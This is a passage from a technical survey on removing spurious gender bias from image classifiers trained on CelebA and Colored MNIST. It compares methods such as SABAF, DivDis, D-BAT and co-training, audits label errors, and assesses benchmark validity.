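The results are very different with the original training set, TrainOri. The next table comes from the later paper by Li and colleagues that introduced their own method, SABAF. It compares SABAF with four methods that use an image generator to add copies of the training photographs with the gender changed. Each cell gives unbiased accuracy followed by bias-conflicting accuracy.

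| Method | TrainOri | TrainEx |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 / 52.5 | 66.1 / 33.9 |
| CGN | 82.7 / 79.8 | 63.4 / 31.5 |
| CAMEL | 86.5 / 82.7 | 64.2 / 32.8 |
| BiaSwap | 88.8 / 85.5 | 66.0 / 33.7 |
| GAN-Debiasing | 88.3 / 85.3 | 66.8 / 32.2 |
| SABAF | 89.8 / 85.3 | 66.3 / 32.2 |
| SABAF with outside photographs | 90.9 / 88.1 | 71.5 / 47.2 |
| SABAF with generated faces | 90.0 / 88.7 | 71.4 / 48.1 |

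BiaSwap beats ERM by 33 points on the conflicting images when trained on TrainOri, but trails it slightly when trained on TrainEx. A generator trained without images of blond men cannot learn which parts of a face to keep unchanged when it changes the gender. Adding generated copies doubled the classifier's training set but brought no gain on TrainEx.

Li and colleagues filled the gap between the two ends with 16 training sets and divided the range into three phases:

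1. From H(Y|A) = 0 up to the breaking point, the methods are no more accurate than ERM, and their features contain as much information about gender.
2. Just beyond the breaking point, I(Z;A) begins to fall and accuracy pulls ahead of ERM's.
3. As the bias weakens further, accuracy approaches its maximum while I(Z;A) drops well below ERM's.

They explain the phases by their bound and the trade-off that follows from it. A simpler cause, the scarcity of conflicting images, probably contributes too. A set that keeps 1% of the conflicting images has 14 blond men among 90,484 photographs. With their batch size of 32, at most 14 of the 2,828 batches in each pass through the data contain a blond man. Methods that compare pairs of images, such as EnD and bias-contrastive learning, therefore almost never have the pair they need in a batch.

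Li and colleagues summarize each method's performance over the strong-bias range by the area under its accuracy curve. Random guessing has an area of 17.5, which is 50% times 0.35, so the range must run from 0 to 0.35 nats. Dividing an area by 0.35 gives the average accuracy. ERM averages 70.5% unbiased accuracy and 49.1% accuracy on the conflicting images. The six methods average 77% to 79% unbiased accuracy and 61% to 68% on the conflicting images, and SABAF without outside images averages 82.6% and 70.3%.

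These averages depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. About half of the range lies below 0.18 nats, where the training sets have at most a tenth of the original exceptions. Averaging over equal steps in the number of exceptions would give more weight to mild bias and make every method that works there look better.

### Filtering gender out of the photographs

SABAF's filter, which redraws each face with its gender made neutral, works in these steps:

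1. An encoder network compresses a photograph x into a code z.
2. A decoder network redraws the face from z and a stated gender. It does so once with the true gender, which gives a copy x̂, and once with a neutral value halfway between the two genders, which gives the filtered image x′.
3. Three helper networks check the results. One is MINE's critic, which estimates how much z reveals about gender. Another predicts gender from the redrawn images, and the third tries to tell filtered images from real photographs.
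4. Training alternates between improving the helpers and improving the encoder and decoder.
5. The finished filter redraws the whole training set, and an ordinary classifier trains on the redrawn images with ERM.

The encoder and decoder minimize

L = L_adv + λ_mi · L_mi + λ_pred · L_pred + λ_rec · L_rec

L_mi is the estimate of I(z;A). Minimizing it pushes gender out of the code, so the decoder has to take gender from the stated value. L_pred is small when the second helper finds the true gender in x̂ and the neutral value in x′. L_rec is the average pixel difference between x and x̂. L_adv penalizes filtered images that, as a group, look different from real ones. The recommended weights are 50 for both λ_mi and λ_pred and 100 for λ_rec.

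No term mentions hair, which is why the filter can train on faces without hair labels.

The filter removes only part of the gender information. After training the filter on TrainOri, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize gender in the filtered images. It was right for 84.7% of balanced test images, compared with 98.3% without the filter. Setting λ_rec to zero lowered gender accuracy to 70.9%, but average accuracy on 23 attributes unrelated to gender also fell, from 81.6% to 43.8%.

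With a filter trained on TrainEx alone, the classifier did no better than ERM. When the filter was also trained on the FFHQ photographs, the classifier correctly classified about 48 more of the 360 conflicting images than ERM did, and about nine fewer of the 360 aligned images.

The published scores don't show what SABAF's classifier learned. A classifier that answers "blond" only for blond women would have 75% unbiased accuracy and 50% accuracy on the conflicting images, close to SABAF's 71.5% and 47.2%. Separate accuracies for blond men and non-blond women would show whether SABAF's classifier follows this rule.

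On Colored MNIST, the extra images were digits in random colors without digit labels. With them, SABAF had no breaking point and beat ERM even at a variance of zero. Li and colleagues also tested extra digits that had a color bias. SABAF then kept its lead only while H(Y|A) in the extra digits was moderately above zero, so its success depends on how well those digits break the link between color and digit.

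### Guessed labels for the outside faces

The six older methods cannot use FFHQ directly because they need a hair label for every image. To include these methods, Li and colleagues trained an ERM network on TrainEx, used it to generate hair labels, called pseudo-labels, for the FFHQ photographs, and added these photographs to the training set. The table gives accuracy on the conflicting test images.

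| Method | TrainEx alone | With pseudo-labeled FFHQ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.9% | 35.3% | 1.4 |
| LNL | 29.7% | 40.6% | 10.8 |
| EnD | 31.3% | 42.9% | 11.5 |
| LfF | 30.5% | 45.5% | 15.1 |
| CSAD | 29.1% | 46.5% | 17.4 |
| Bias-contrastive learning | 33.4% | 46.9% | 13.4 |
| Domain-independent training | 33.9% | 46.9% | 13.0 |
| SABAF | 32.2% | 48.7% | 16.5 |

These labels help even though the network that produced them gets about two thirds of the conflicting CelebA images wrong. Each conflicting face that it labels correctly is an exception of the kind that TrainEx lacks, so the enlarged training set has H(Y|A) above zero and the bias-removal methods can learn from these exceptions. ERM gains little because the exceptions are still rare and it gives them no extra weight.

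Most of SABAF's advantage disappears in this comparison. Domain-independent training with pseudo-labels reaches 46.9%, and SABAF with FFHQ but no pseudo-labels reaches 47.2%, a difference of one photograph. When both use pseudo-labels, SABAF leads by 1.8 points, or about seven photographs, but the 95% interval from sampling 360 images is about ±5 points. Using outside faces affects accuracy more than the choice among the better methods does.

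### Two models that disagree

The method of Lee and colleagues, which trains several output heads to give independent answers on unlabeled images, is called DivDis. Its training objective is

Σ (classification loss of each head) + λ₁ · Σ I(head i; head j) + λ₂ · Σ KL(answers of head i ‖ expected answers)

The first term uses the labeled training images, and the other two use unlabeled images from the test distribution. The second term is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads. The third uses KL, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to keep a head from giving every unlabeled image the same label.

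Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough. If one head classifies faces by gender, another could disagree on every unlabeled face by reversing the first head's answers while still using gender. The two heads' answers would have maximal mutual information, so DivDis penalizes this pair. A head that uses gender and a head that uses hair avoid the penalty if hair and gender are independent in the unlabeled images.

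In some experiments, one label was enough to choose between the DivDis heads, because the label of any image on which they disagree distinguishes them. On training sets with no exceptions to the bias, DivDis with four labels from the test distribution did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. A DivDis training step takes roughly twice as much time and memory as an ERM step.

D-BAT trains its models in sequence. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train a model h₁ in the ordinary way. They then train h₂ to fit the same labels while paying a penalty on each unlabeled image:

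penalty = −ln [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and the other terms are defined similarly, so the bracket is the probability that the two models disagree. Training both models at once was unstable.

Suppose h₁ has learned gender and is always 90% sure of its answer. On an unlabeled photograph of a blond man, a second model, h₂, receives a penalty of 0.20 if it is 90% sure of "blond" and 1.71 if it copies h₁. This pushes h₂ toward using hair color. On a photograph of a blond woman, however, the correct answer agrees with h₁, so a model that recognizes hair color receives the 1.71 penalty.

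This explains why Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT needs unlabeled images on which the shortcut is always wrong, while DivDis does best when the shortcut is right for half of them. The TrainEx rule is right for 56% of the photographs in CelebA's official validation set, so DivDis should suit that set much better than D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues developed ACE to try to make this choice less delicate.

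*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) uses two models that differ by design on a fully biased CelebA task. The task reverses the usual roles, so gender is the target and hair color is the bias attribute. The labeled set had 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men, and a second, unlabeled set had 1,000 photographs from each of the four combinations of gender and hair color. One model received only the edges in each image, found by the Canny edge detector, which discards color. The other, a BagNet, used only small patches and so depended on texture and color.

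They combined the two models by co-training:

1. Train each model on the labeled images.
2. Let both models label the unlabeled images, and keep the labels of which each is most confident.
3. Continue training both models on the enlarged set, and repeat with 5% more of the unlabeled images each time.
4. After 20 rounds, train a standard network from scratch on the original and the new labels.

The next table shows how accurately this final network recognizes gender on the official test set, where a classifier that used only hair color would score 50.2%. The comparison method is self-training, in which a single standard network labels the images for its own further training.

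| Test images | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Non-blond women | 47.1% | 86.7% |
| Blond men | 55.6% | 79.4% |
| Non-blond men | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| All | 71.9% | 92.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the two groups missing from the labeled set. The edge model alone, trained on the 1,000 labeled images, already reached 80.9%, because removing color removes most of the bias attribute. The rest of the improvement came from unlabeled photographs that broke the bias. When Jain and colleagues replaced the balanced unlabeled photographs with 4,000 that all followed the bias, co-training ended at 78.5%, slightly below where the edge model started.

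The recipe would not transfer to the usual blond-hair task. There, hair color is the target, and an edge detector would throw it away.

### One missing group

In 2025, Park and colleagues tested a case between strong and extreme bias, on a Colored MNIST with two classes, two colors and 25% flipped labels. They left out every training image with label 0 and the second color. Of the remaining 30,000 images, 15,249 had label 0 and the first color, 3,000 had label 1 and the first color, and 11,751 had label 1 and the second color.

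One group is empty, but H(Y|A) is 0.27 nats rather than the 0 that defines extreme bias, because only the second color determines the label. This bias is weaker than in the training sets where color and label agree 95% or 99% of the time. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | 95% agreement (0.20 nats) | 99% agreement (0.06 nats) | One group missing (0.27 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
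| LISA | 71.4% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| PDE | 70.0% | 47.5% | 8.3% |
| Resampling | 70.7% | 45.4% | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 70.7% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| SCER | 72.8% | 56.0% | 59.6% |

Resampling does far worse when a group is empty than when the smallest group has 138 images, as in the 99% set, because it has no images from the empty group to draw. H(Y|A) ranks the three training sets in the wrong order for this method. Papers on strong bias should therefore report the size of the smallest group as well as the bias strength.

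SCER leads Group DRO by 15.5 points. It can still work with three groups because it needs only the difference between two colors within one class and the difference between two classes within one color. The first can be computed from the images with label 1, and the second from those with the first color. On TrainEx, each hair color occurs with only one gender, so neither difference exists and SCER could not be computed.

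Park and colleagues also used validation images to choose settings and stopping times for all the methods in this comparison, and roughly 2,500 of these 10,000 images come from the group that the training set lacks. The ranking is fair because every method had the same help, but the 59.6% does not show how well SCER does without any images from that group.

### Extra images change the problem

The best scores in this area come from experiments that gave the method information about the missing groups, though they differ in how much they gave.

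| Experiment | Images beyond the biased training set | Labels on those images |
|---|---|---|
| Six methods on TrainEx | None | None |
| SABAF with outside faces | FFHQ or generated faces | Gender |
| Six methods with pseudo-labels | FFHQ | Gender, and hair color guessed by an ERM network |
| DivDis | Unlabeled images from the test distribution | Target labels for up to 16 images |
| Co-training | 4,000 photographs balanced by group | None |
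| SCER with one group missing | 10,000 validation digits with balanced colors | Digit class and color |

Methods that use FFHQ solve a different problem from methods that use only TrainEx, and a single ranking hides this difference. The pseudo-labeling experiment is the fairest of these comparisons because it gave every method, including ERM, the same faces.

Even that comparison omits an obvious baseline. With a large collection of outside faces, one could have people label the hair color of a few hundred and then refit the last layer of an ERM network on a balanced sample. A general model such as Qwen2-VL could also do the labeling. It classifies nearly all of CelebA's blond men as blond, so its labels for FFHQ should be far better than those of a network trained on TrainEx. Such labels would give the training set reliable exceptions to the bias, so the ordinary balancing methods would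 apply. A method for extreme bias that relies on outside images should have to beat this baseline, and the comparison should state the cost of the labels for both.

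## Faults in the images and labels

Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label 1,000 random CelebA images from cropped faces. The annotators disagreed on blond hair for 101 images and on the *Male* attribute for 23. They agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. Part of the problem is that the field uses informal definitions, with no agreed boundary between blond and light brown hair.

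### How often CelebA's labels are wrong

Some of CelebA's labels also contradict each other. The dataset contains some photographs more than once, because websites copy and edit pictures. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. The two copies had different labels for blond hair in 112 pairs and for *Male* in 12. The blond contradictions make up only 2.2% of all pairs, but most pairs show people who are clearly not blond. Among the 859 pairs in which at least one copy is labeled blond, 13% are contradictory. These counts do not include errors that the labelers made on both copies.

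Other checks give error rates of the same order. *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) had three people judge 50 images with each label value. About 3 of the 50 images labeled blond were not blond, and about 3 of the 50 labeled not blond were blond. All 100 *Male* labels were right. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) judged 15 of 100 random images mislabeled, which suggests about 30,000 in the whole dataset. That review looked at tags such as necklaces, eyeglasses and smiling, so its figure shows how careless the labeling was in general but doesn't directly measure errors in the hair labels.

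Puli and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 CelebA images with groups of equal size, so that it could not use gender as a shortcut, and its accuracy on the worst group was still only 89%. Its errors included many images of visibly blond people labeled "not blond", one of them a man. These errors show that some labels are wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of wrong labels, because they cover only images on which the network and the label disagree.

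Wu and colleagues discarded 166 CelebA images as unusable, including some with no visible face. They cite an earlier cleaning of the identity labels that left 197,477 images of 9,996 people, but they found more identity errors after that cleaning. If identity labels are wrong, the official split may put the same person in more than one set.

### What a few errors do to a group of 180

Suppose a share e of the 180 test images labeled as blond men do not show blond hair, and a classifier judges the true hair color correctly with probability a. If the errors are random, its expected score is

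measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier that makes no mistakes about hair therefore scores 1 − e. The last column of the table applies the formula to 91.4%, the best CelebA score in the comparison by Park and colleagues, and assumes that blond men were the worst group.

| Wrong hair labels among the 180 | Score of a perfect hair classifier | True accuracy behind a score of 91.4% |
|---|---|---|
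| 0 | 100% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 15 | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| 18 | 90.0% | Impossible |

Eleven wrong labels correspond to the 6% error rate that Terhörst and colleagues found among images labeled blond. At that rate, the leading methods would be within about three points of the highest accuracy the labels allow, and labeling errors would account for most of the gap to 100%.

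But 6% is the rate for blond people in general, and about 94% of the images labeled blond show women, so a random sample of 50 contains about three men. The rate among men could well be higher, because non-blond men far outnumber blond men. If labelers mistakenly marked 0.2% of all non-blond people as blond, the label would be wrong for about 15 of the 180 men labeled blond in the test set (8%), but for only about 20 of the 2,480 women (0.8%).

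However, the general model Qwen2-VL scored 96.6% on CelebA's blond men, disagreeing with the label on only about 60 of the 1,749. Unless the model answers "blond" too readily, few of these labels can be plainly wrong.

Errors in the *Male* label have the opposite effect. A blond woman mislabeled as male counts as a blond man, and a classifier that relies on gender predicts her hair color correctly, which raises the score. Wu and colleagues judged the label wrong in 4.2% of 500 images labeled male. If that rate held for the 7,715 test images labeled male, and a fifth of the mislabeled women were blond, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be women. This is hard to believe, because such a rate should have produced well over a hundred duplicates with conflicting labels instead of 12, unless the labelers made the same mistake on both copies.

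None of these audits counts the errors among blond men separately, and the group needs its own count. Two people could do this quickly by looking at all 180 full photographs and judging hair and gender separately, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. The count would have no sampling error because it would cover the entire group. It would still miss blond men among the 7,535 men labeled not blond, but a general model could pick out candidates for a second look.

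The ceiling in the table also assumes that label errors are random, but a network can learn errors that follow a pattern. Wu and colleagues showed this with the attribute "mouth slightly open". About 21% of the images without this label should have had it, so a flawless classifier would match only about 88% of the original labels. Four networks trained on the original labels matched 94% of the original test labels because they had learned the labelers' systematic errors. On corrected test labels, the same networks scored about 85% to 86%, while networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored about 95%.

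If CelebA's labelers called the same shade of hair blond on a woman and brown on a man, gender would help predict the label even for someone who saw the hair perfectly, and a method that ignored gender would score lower. Correcting only the test labels would not fully solve the problem, because a network trained on the old labels would then get the corrected ones wrong. Experimenters can report scores on both the original and the corrected test labels.

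### Exceptions left in the extreme training set

Wrong labels do more damage in TrainEx. Li and colleagues used the labels to remove its exceptions, so a blond man labeled "not blond" remains and teaches the network to answer "not blond". A dark-haired woman labeled "blond" also remains. A network that answers "blond" for women and "not blond" for men matches both labels, although both are wrong about hair color. If 6% of the 22,880 blond labels in TrainEx are wrong, predicting from hair color fails on about 1,400 images that predicting from gender gets right. Gender is then the better predictor of the label, whereas the two would be equally good if the labels were correct.

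A wrong *Male* label has the opposite effect. A dark-haired woman labeled male stays in TrainEx as "not blond", and her image gives the network a real exception to the bias. At an error rate of 4.2%, about 2,800 of the 66,874 TrainEx images labeled male would show such women, and at a tenth of that rate about 280 would. Even 280 might be enough for a method that gives more weight to rare examples.

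H(Y|A) = 0 therefore holds for the labels in TrainEx but may not hold for the faces. Before calling such a set extreme, an experimenter should run an independent gender classifier on it and inspect the images where the classifier and the label disagree.

### Hair color goes with more than gender

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, counted other attributes that are associated with hair color across all 202,599 images. The table compares their counts with those for gender. The odds ratio is the odds of being blond with the attribute divided by the odds without it, and the last column shows how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about hair color.

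| Attribute | Among blond | Among not blond | Odds ratio | Nats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled female | 94.2% | 52.1% | 15 | 0.057 |
| Neither bald nor wearing a hat | 99.4% | 91.8% | 16 | 0.009 |
| Wavy hair | 46.3% | 29.5% | 2.1 | 0.008 |

Hats and baldness are as closely tied to the label as gender is, but they occur in only 7% of the images. They are unusual shortcuts because a hat hides the hair and a bald person has little of it, so "not blond" is a reasonable answer. The counts do not separate men from women, so gender may explain part of each link. Counting within each gender in the label file would show whether it does.

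Hair length probably matters more, but CelebA has no label for it. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues judged by eye that short hair correlates with "not blond". *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) likewise describes most of the blond people as women with long hair.

A method can therefore raise accuracy on blond men without reducing the network's reliance on gender, if it makes the network rely less on long hair. It can also remove the reliance on gender but not on hair length, in which case accuracy would still suffer on short-haired blond women. Accuracy on the four standard groups does not distinguish these outcomes. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) mapped a network's features and found the known weak spot, blond men, and a second one that the standard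 groups hide, blond women playing sports. These women belong to the blond women group, whose 2,480 test images networks usually classify well.

Hair length and waves also cause problems for methods that assume the shortcut occupies a separate part of the picture. *Decompose-and-Compose* finds the region that an ERM network relies on, pastes it into an image of the other class, and retrains the last layer on the composites. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, its worst-group accuracy was 92.3%, level with last-layer retraining on balanced groups. On CelebA it reached 81.9%, while last-layer retraining on balanced groups reached 88.3%. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues attribute the lower CelebA score to hair volume, a misleading cue that is part of the hair itself.

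Their validation scores fit that explanation. The method must classify the region the network relies on most as either the object or the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the wrong classification lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.4% to 22.6%. On CelebA it made almost no difference (84.6% and 83.9%), because both halves of the cut contained some hair.

To find out which cue a method has removed, one could label hair length for the 180 blond men and a few hundred blond women, then compare long-haired men with short-haired women. Accuracy should rise for the long-haired men if the method has removed gender, and for the short-haired women if it has removed hair length.

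### Gender as a yes-or-no label

The *Male* label records a stranger's judgment of a photograph. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adult participants. They chose between two answers, and the people in the pictures were not consulted, so "labeled male" describes the group more accurately than "men".

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that researchers should stop using CelebA for benchmarking. They object that the task ties hair color to an externally assigned binary gender attribute, which reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They treat whether the benchmark is acceptable as a separate question from whether it measures anything.

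On the second question, their own results are the best argument for keeping it. They ask three things of a benchmark:

- ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as others of similar difficulty do.

CelebA did well on all three. It also had the highest K, the paper's measure of how much harder the shortcut makes a task. K is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that a network trained with group reweighting gives to the worst group's correct labels, and the denominator is the probability that an ERM network gives to them. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST.

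There are also practical reasons to keep using CelebA. Its bias comes from real photographs, whereas Waterbirds uses pasted backgrounds, and researchers can compare a new method with years of published scores. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept the blond-hair task in 2026 while acknowledging that the labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

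These reasons do not answer the objection, since a dataset can be a good test and still be one that people should not use. They do show that researchers would lose something by giving up CelebA, though the loss would be moderate. Waterbirds did better than CelebA on the third criterion, and a new method needs testing on more than one dataset anyway. A researcher who keeps CelebA for comparison with older work should at least explain what the label records and avoid presenting the result as a finding about men and women.

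An experimenter could also keep the photographs and choose a different bias attribute. Lee and colleagues used high cheekbones, but the two annotators of Wu and colleagues disagreed on that label for 512 of 1,000 images, about as often as if they had tossed coins. A worst group defined by that label has no clear meaning. Eyeglasses are a far safer choice, since the annotators disagreed on only 3 of 1,000 images and the duplicates contained 10 contradictions. Selecting images so that glasses go with hair color would avoid the gender label but leave the errors in the hair labels.

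### Color as an artificial bias

Colored MNIST has no disputed labels of this kind, because a program assigns the colors. But the resulting bias hardly resembles the ones people worry about.

Converting Colored MNIST images to gray removes nearly all of the color bias. Bell and colleagues use this case to show that a correlation in the data is not enough to cause harm, because a network that sees only gray values cannot use color, however well color predicts the digit.

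Color is also easy to learn. Every inked pixel has it, so a classifier needs only the average color, while recognizing a digit requires combining pixels across the image. Puli and colleagues used a synthetic task to show how much such an advantage matters. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. One was the correct label, −1 or 1, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise.

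A linear classifier fitted all 1,000 of its training examples, but it classified less than 40% of examples correctly when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the large shortcut for most training examples and memorized the exceptions from their noise, although its inputs included the correct answer. Training losses that discourage overconfidence raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

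Colored digits favor methods that treat whatever a network learns first as the bias, such as LfF and JTT, because that assumption is nearly always right for them. It can fail on other images. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that ERM networks focused mostly on the shortcut in Dominoes, an artificial set that joins handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, but mostly on the bird in Waterbirds.

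The experimenter knows the bias in Colored MNIST in advance. In practice, finding the shortcut is often the hardest part of removing bias, and Colored MNIST does not test this unless the experimenter withholds the color labels from the method.

Colored MNIST's clean bias is still useful because the experimenter controls it. They can set H(Y|A) to any value, including exactly zero, without the hidden exceptions that TrainEx may contain. They also choose the rate of label errors and keep the original labels, so they can score a classifier against both the noisy and the true labels. The 75% accuracy ceiling of the two-label version is known from its construction, whereas the ceiling for CelebA's blond men is a guess.

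An experimenter can also show a classifier the same digit in all ten colors, a test that photographs do not allow. The share of digits for which the answer changes directly measures the classifier's reliance on color, without dividing the images into groups.

The same control makes Colored MNIST useful for studying CelebA's faults. For example, one can flip 6% of the labels in only the rarest group, in both the training and test images, and check whether the methods still rank in the same order. If the order changes at that rate, researchers cannot tell which method is better from small differences on CelebA's 180 blond men until someone has checked those men's labels.

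## Whether results carry over to other tasks

In the published results of SubpopBench, last-layer retraining (DFR) had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, which shows objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light. Bell and colleagues found that the methods' scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and that those on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly positively correlated. The scores vary about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++ (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so Waterbirds is not simply too easy to separate the methods.

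### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues have a measure for each of their three requirements:

- **ERM must fail:** the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Methods must get different scores:** the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks must agree:** how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the methods falls per unit of difference in K, the difficulty statistic.

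| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Spread of methods | Agreement slope | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss, 75.08% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 86.98% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.09% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Resampling, 80.00% |
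| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Group DRO, 91.75% |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Class-balanced retraining (CRT), 78.22% |

CelebA and Colored MNIST meet all three requirements, and ImageNetBG meets none. Animals vs. Plants fails the third, as it should, because Bell and colleagues built it as a control with a shortcut that networks can hardly detect. The cutoffs are a matter of judgment. For example, a spread of 2.16 points fails the second requirement, while 2.96 passes.

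### How K measures difficulty

K compares two networks on the worst test group, with images X and correct labels Y:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, ERM network) ]

K depends on how often the target and attribute occur together and how easily a network learns each. Mutual information between the labels reflects only how often they occur together.

Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it. Using Group DRO as the comparison network hardly changed the values, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

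The published values of K are so small that they must be per-image averages. If the logarithm is natural, CelebA's value of 2.39 means the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 11 times the probability that ERM does. For Colored MNIST the factor is only 2.2, although ERM's accuracy varies more across groups there.

Label noise probably explains the low K on Colored MNIST. The best score, 71%, fits the two-class version of the dataset, in which a quarter of the labels are flipped. Suppose color agrees with the label in 80% of the training images. On images with a misleading color, a classifier that weighs shape and color optimally has an average log probability of −1.28 for the correct label, and one that uses only shape has −0.56. The difference is about 0.7, close to the published K of 0.80. Color is a strong shortcut in this dataset, but with so many flipped labels, no calibrated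 classifier can be confident enough to produce a high K.

K is also unreliable at extreme bias. In TrainEx, two of the four groups have no images, so balancing the groups only balances the classes. Reweighting therefore does no more than ERM to discourage the network from using gender. Both networks should fail on blond men, and K should be close to zero, as it is for a harmless correlation.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

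Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its K, find the benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tested this approach on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

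| Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark's best method | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
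| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Dollar Street shows household objects from different parts of the world. Choosing the method that did best on the most similar benchmark gave the best or tied-for-best result on five of the eight datasets, but the margins are small. On CelebA, the chosen method beat Group DRO by 0.2 points, equivalent to a third of one image of a blond man. Using resampling on every dataset would have given a better average.

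The loss on MetaShift accounts for this, and MetaShift is the only dataset for which Colored MNIST guided the choice. CelebA guided no choices, because its K differs from its nearest neighbor's by about one unit.

Reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT had high median scores across the benchmarks, and their scores varied little from one benchmark to another. A result on CelebA or Colored MNIST that favors simple balancing is therefore more likely to carry over to other tasks than one that favors a specialized method.

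### More groups and slower shortcuts

CelebA has two classes and four groups, and networks learn its shortcut early in training. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 models to see what happens when these conditions change. One of their datasets, SpuCoSun, has four classes of scenes, such as residential and recreational. An image generator added an object to each scene, and in 98.5% of the training images the object's category matches the scene's class.

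SpuCoSun comes in two versions that differ only in the added objects. In the fast version, every recreational scene that follows the bias contains a golf ball. In the slow version, each of these scenes contains a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so a network takes longer to learn the shortcut. The bias strength H(Y|A) is 0.09 nats in both. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA | SpuCoSun, fast | SpuCoSun, slow |
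|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Tuning only | 78.7% | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Tuning only | 81.5% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Tuning only | 86.5% | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Tuning only | 78.9% | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.4% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| DFR | Validation | 89.1% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | Training | 88.6% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Training | 89.4% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
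| PDE | Training | 91.0% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups from a network trained with ERM. Their average is 0.3 points below that of the three methods with training labels on the fast version, but 6.4 points below on the slow version. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that learns the shortcut slowly already uses some of the correct features early in training, so its early behavior no longer separates the exceptions from the rest.

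The evidence for any single method is weaker because each test group has about 250 images, so the 95% interval for a score near 66% is about ±6 points. EIIL even did slightly better on the slow version.

Worst-group accuracy also falls further behind average accuracy as the number of groups grows. Averaged over the methods, the gap was at most 5 points on datasets with 4 groups, about 10 with 8 groups and 18 with 16. Sampling error explains part of this increase. If a model's true accuracy were 75% in each of 16 groups of 250 images, its lowest measured group accuracy would average about 70%. Joshi and colleagues also note that changing the number of groups inevitably changes other properties of the data.

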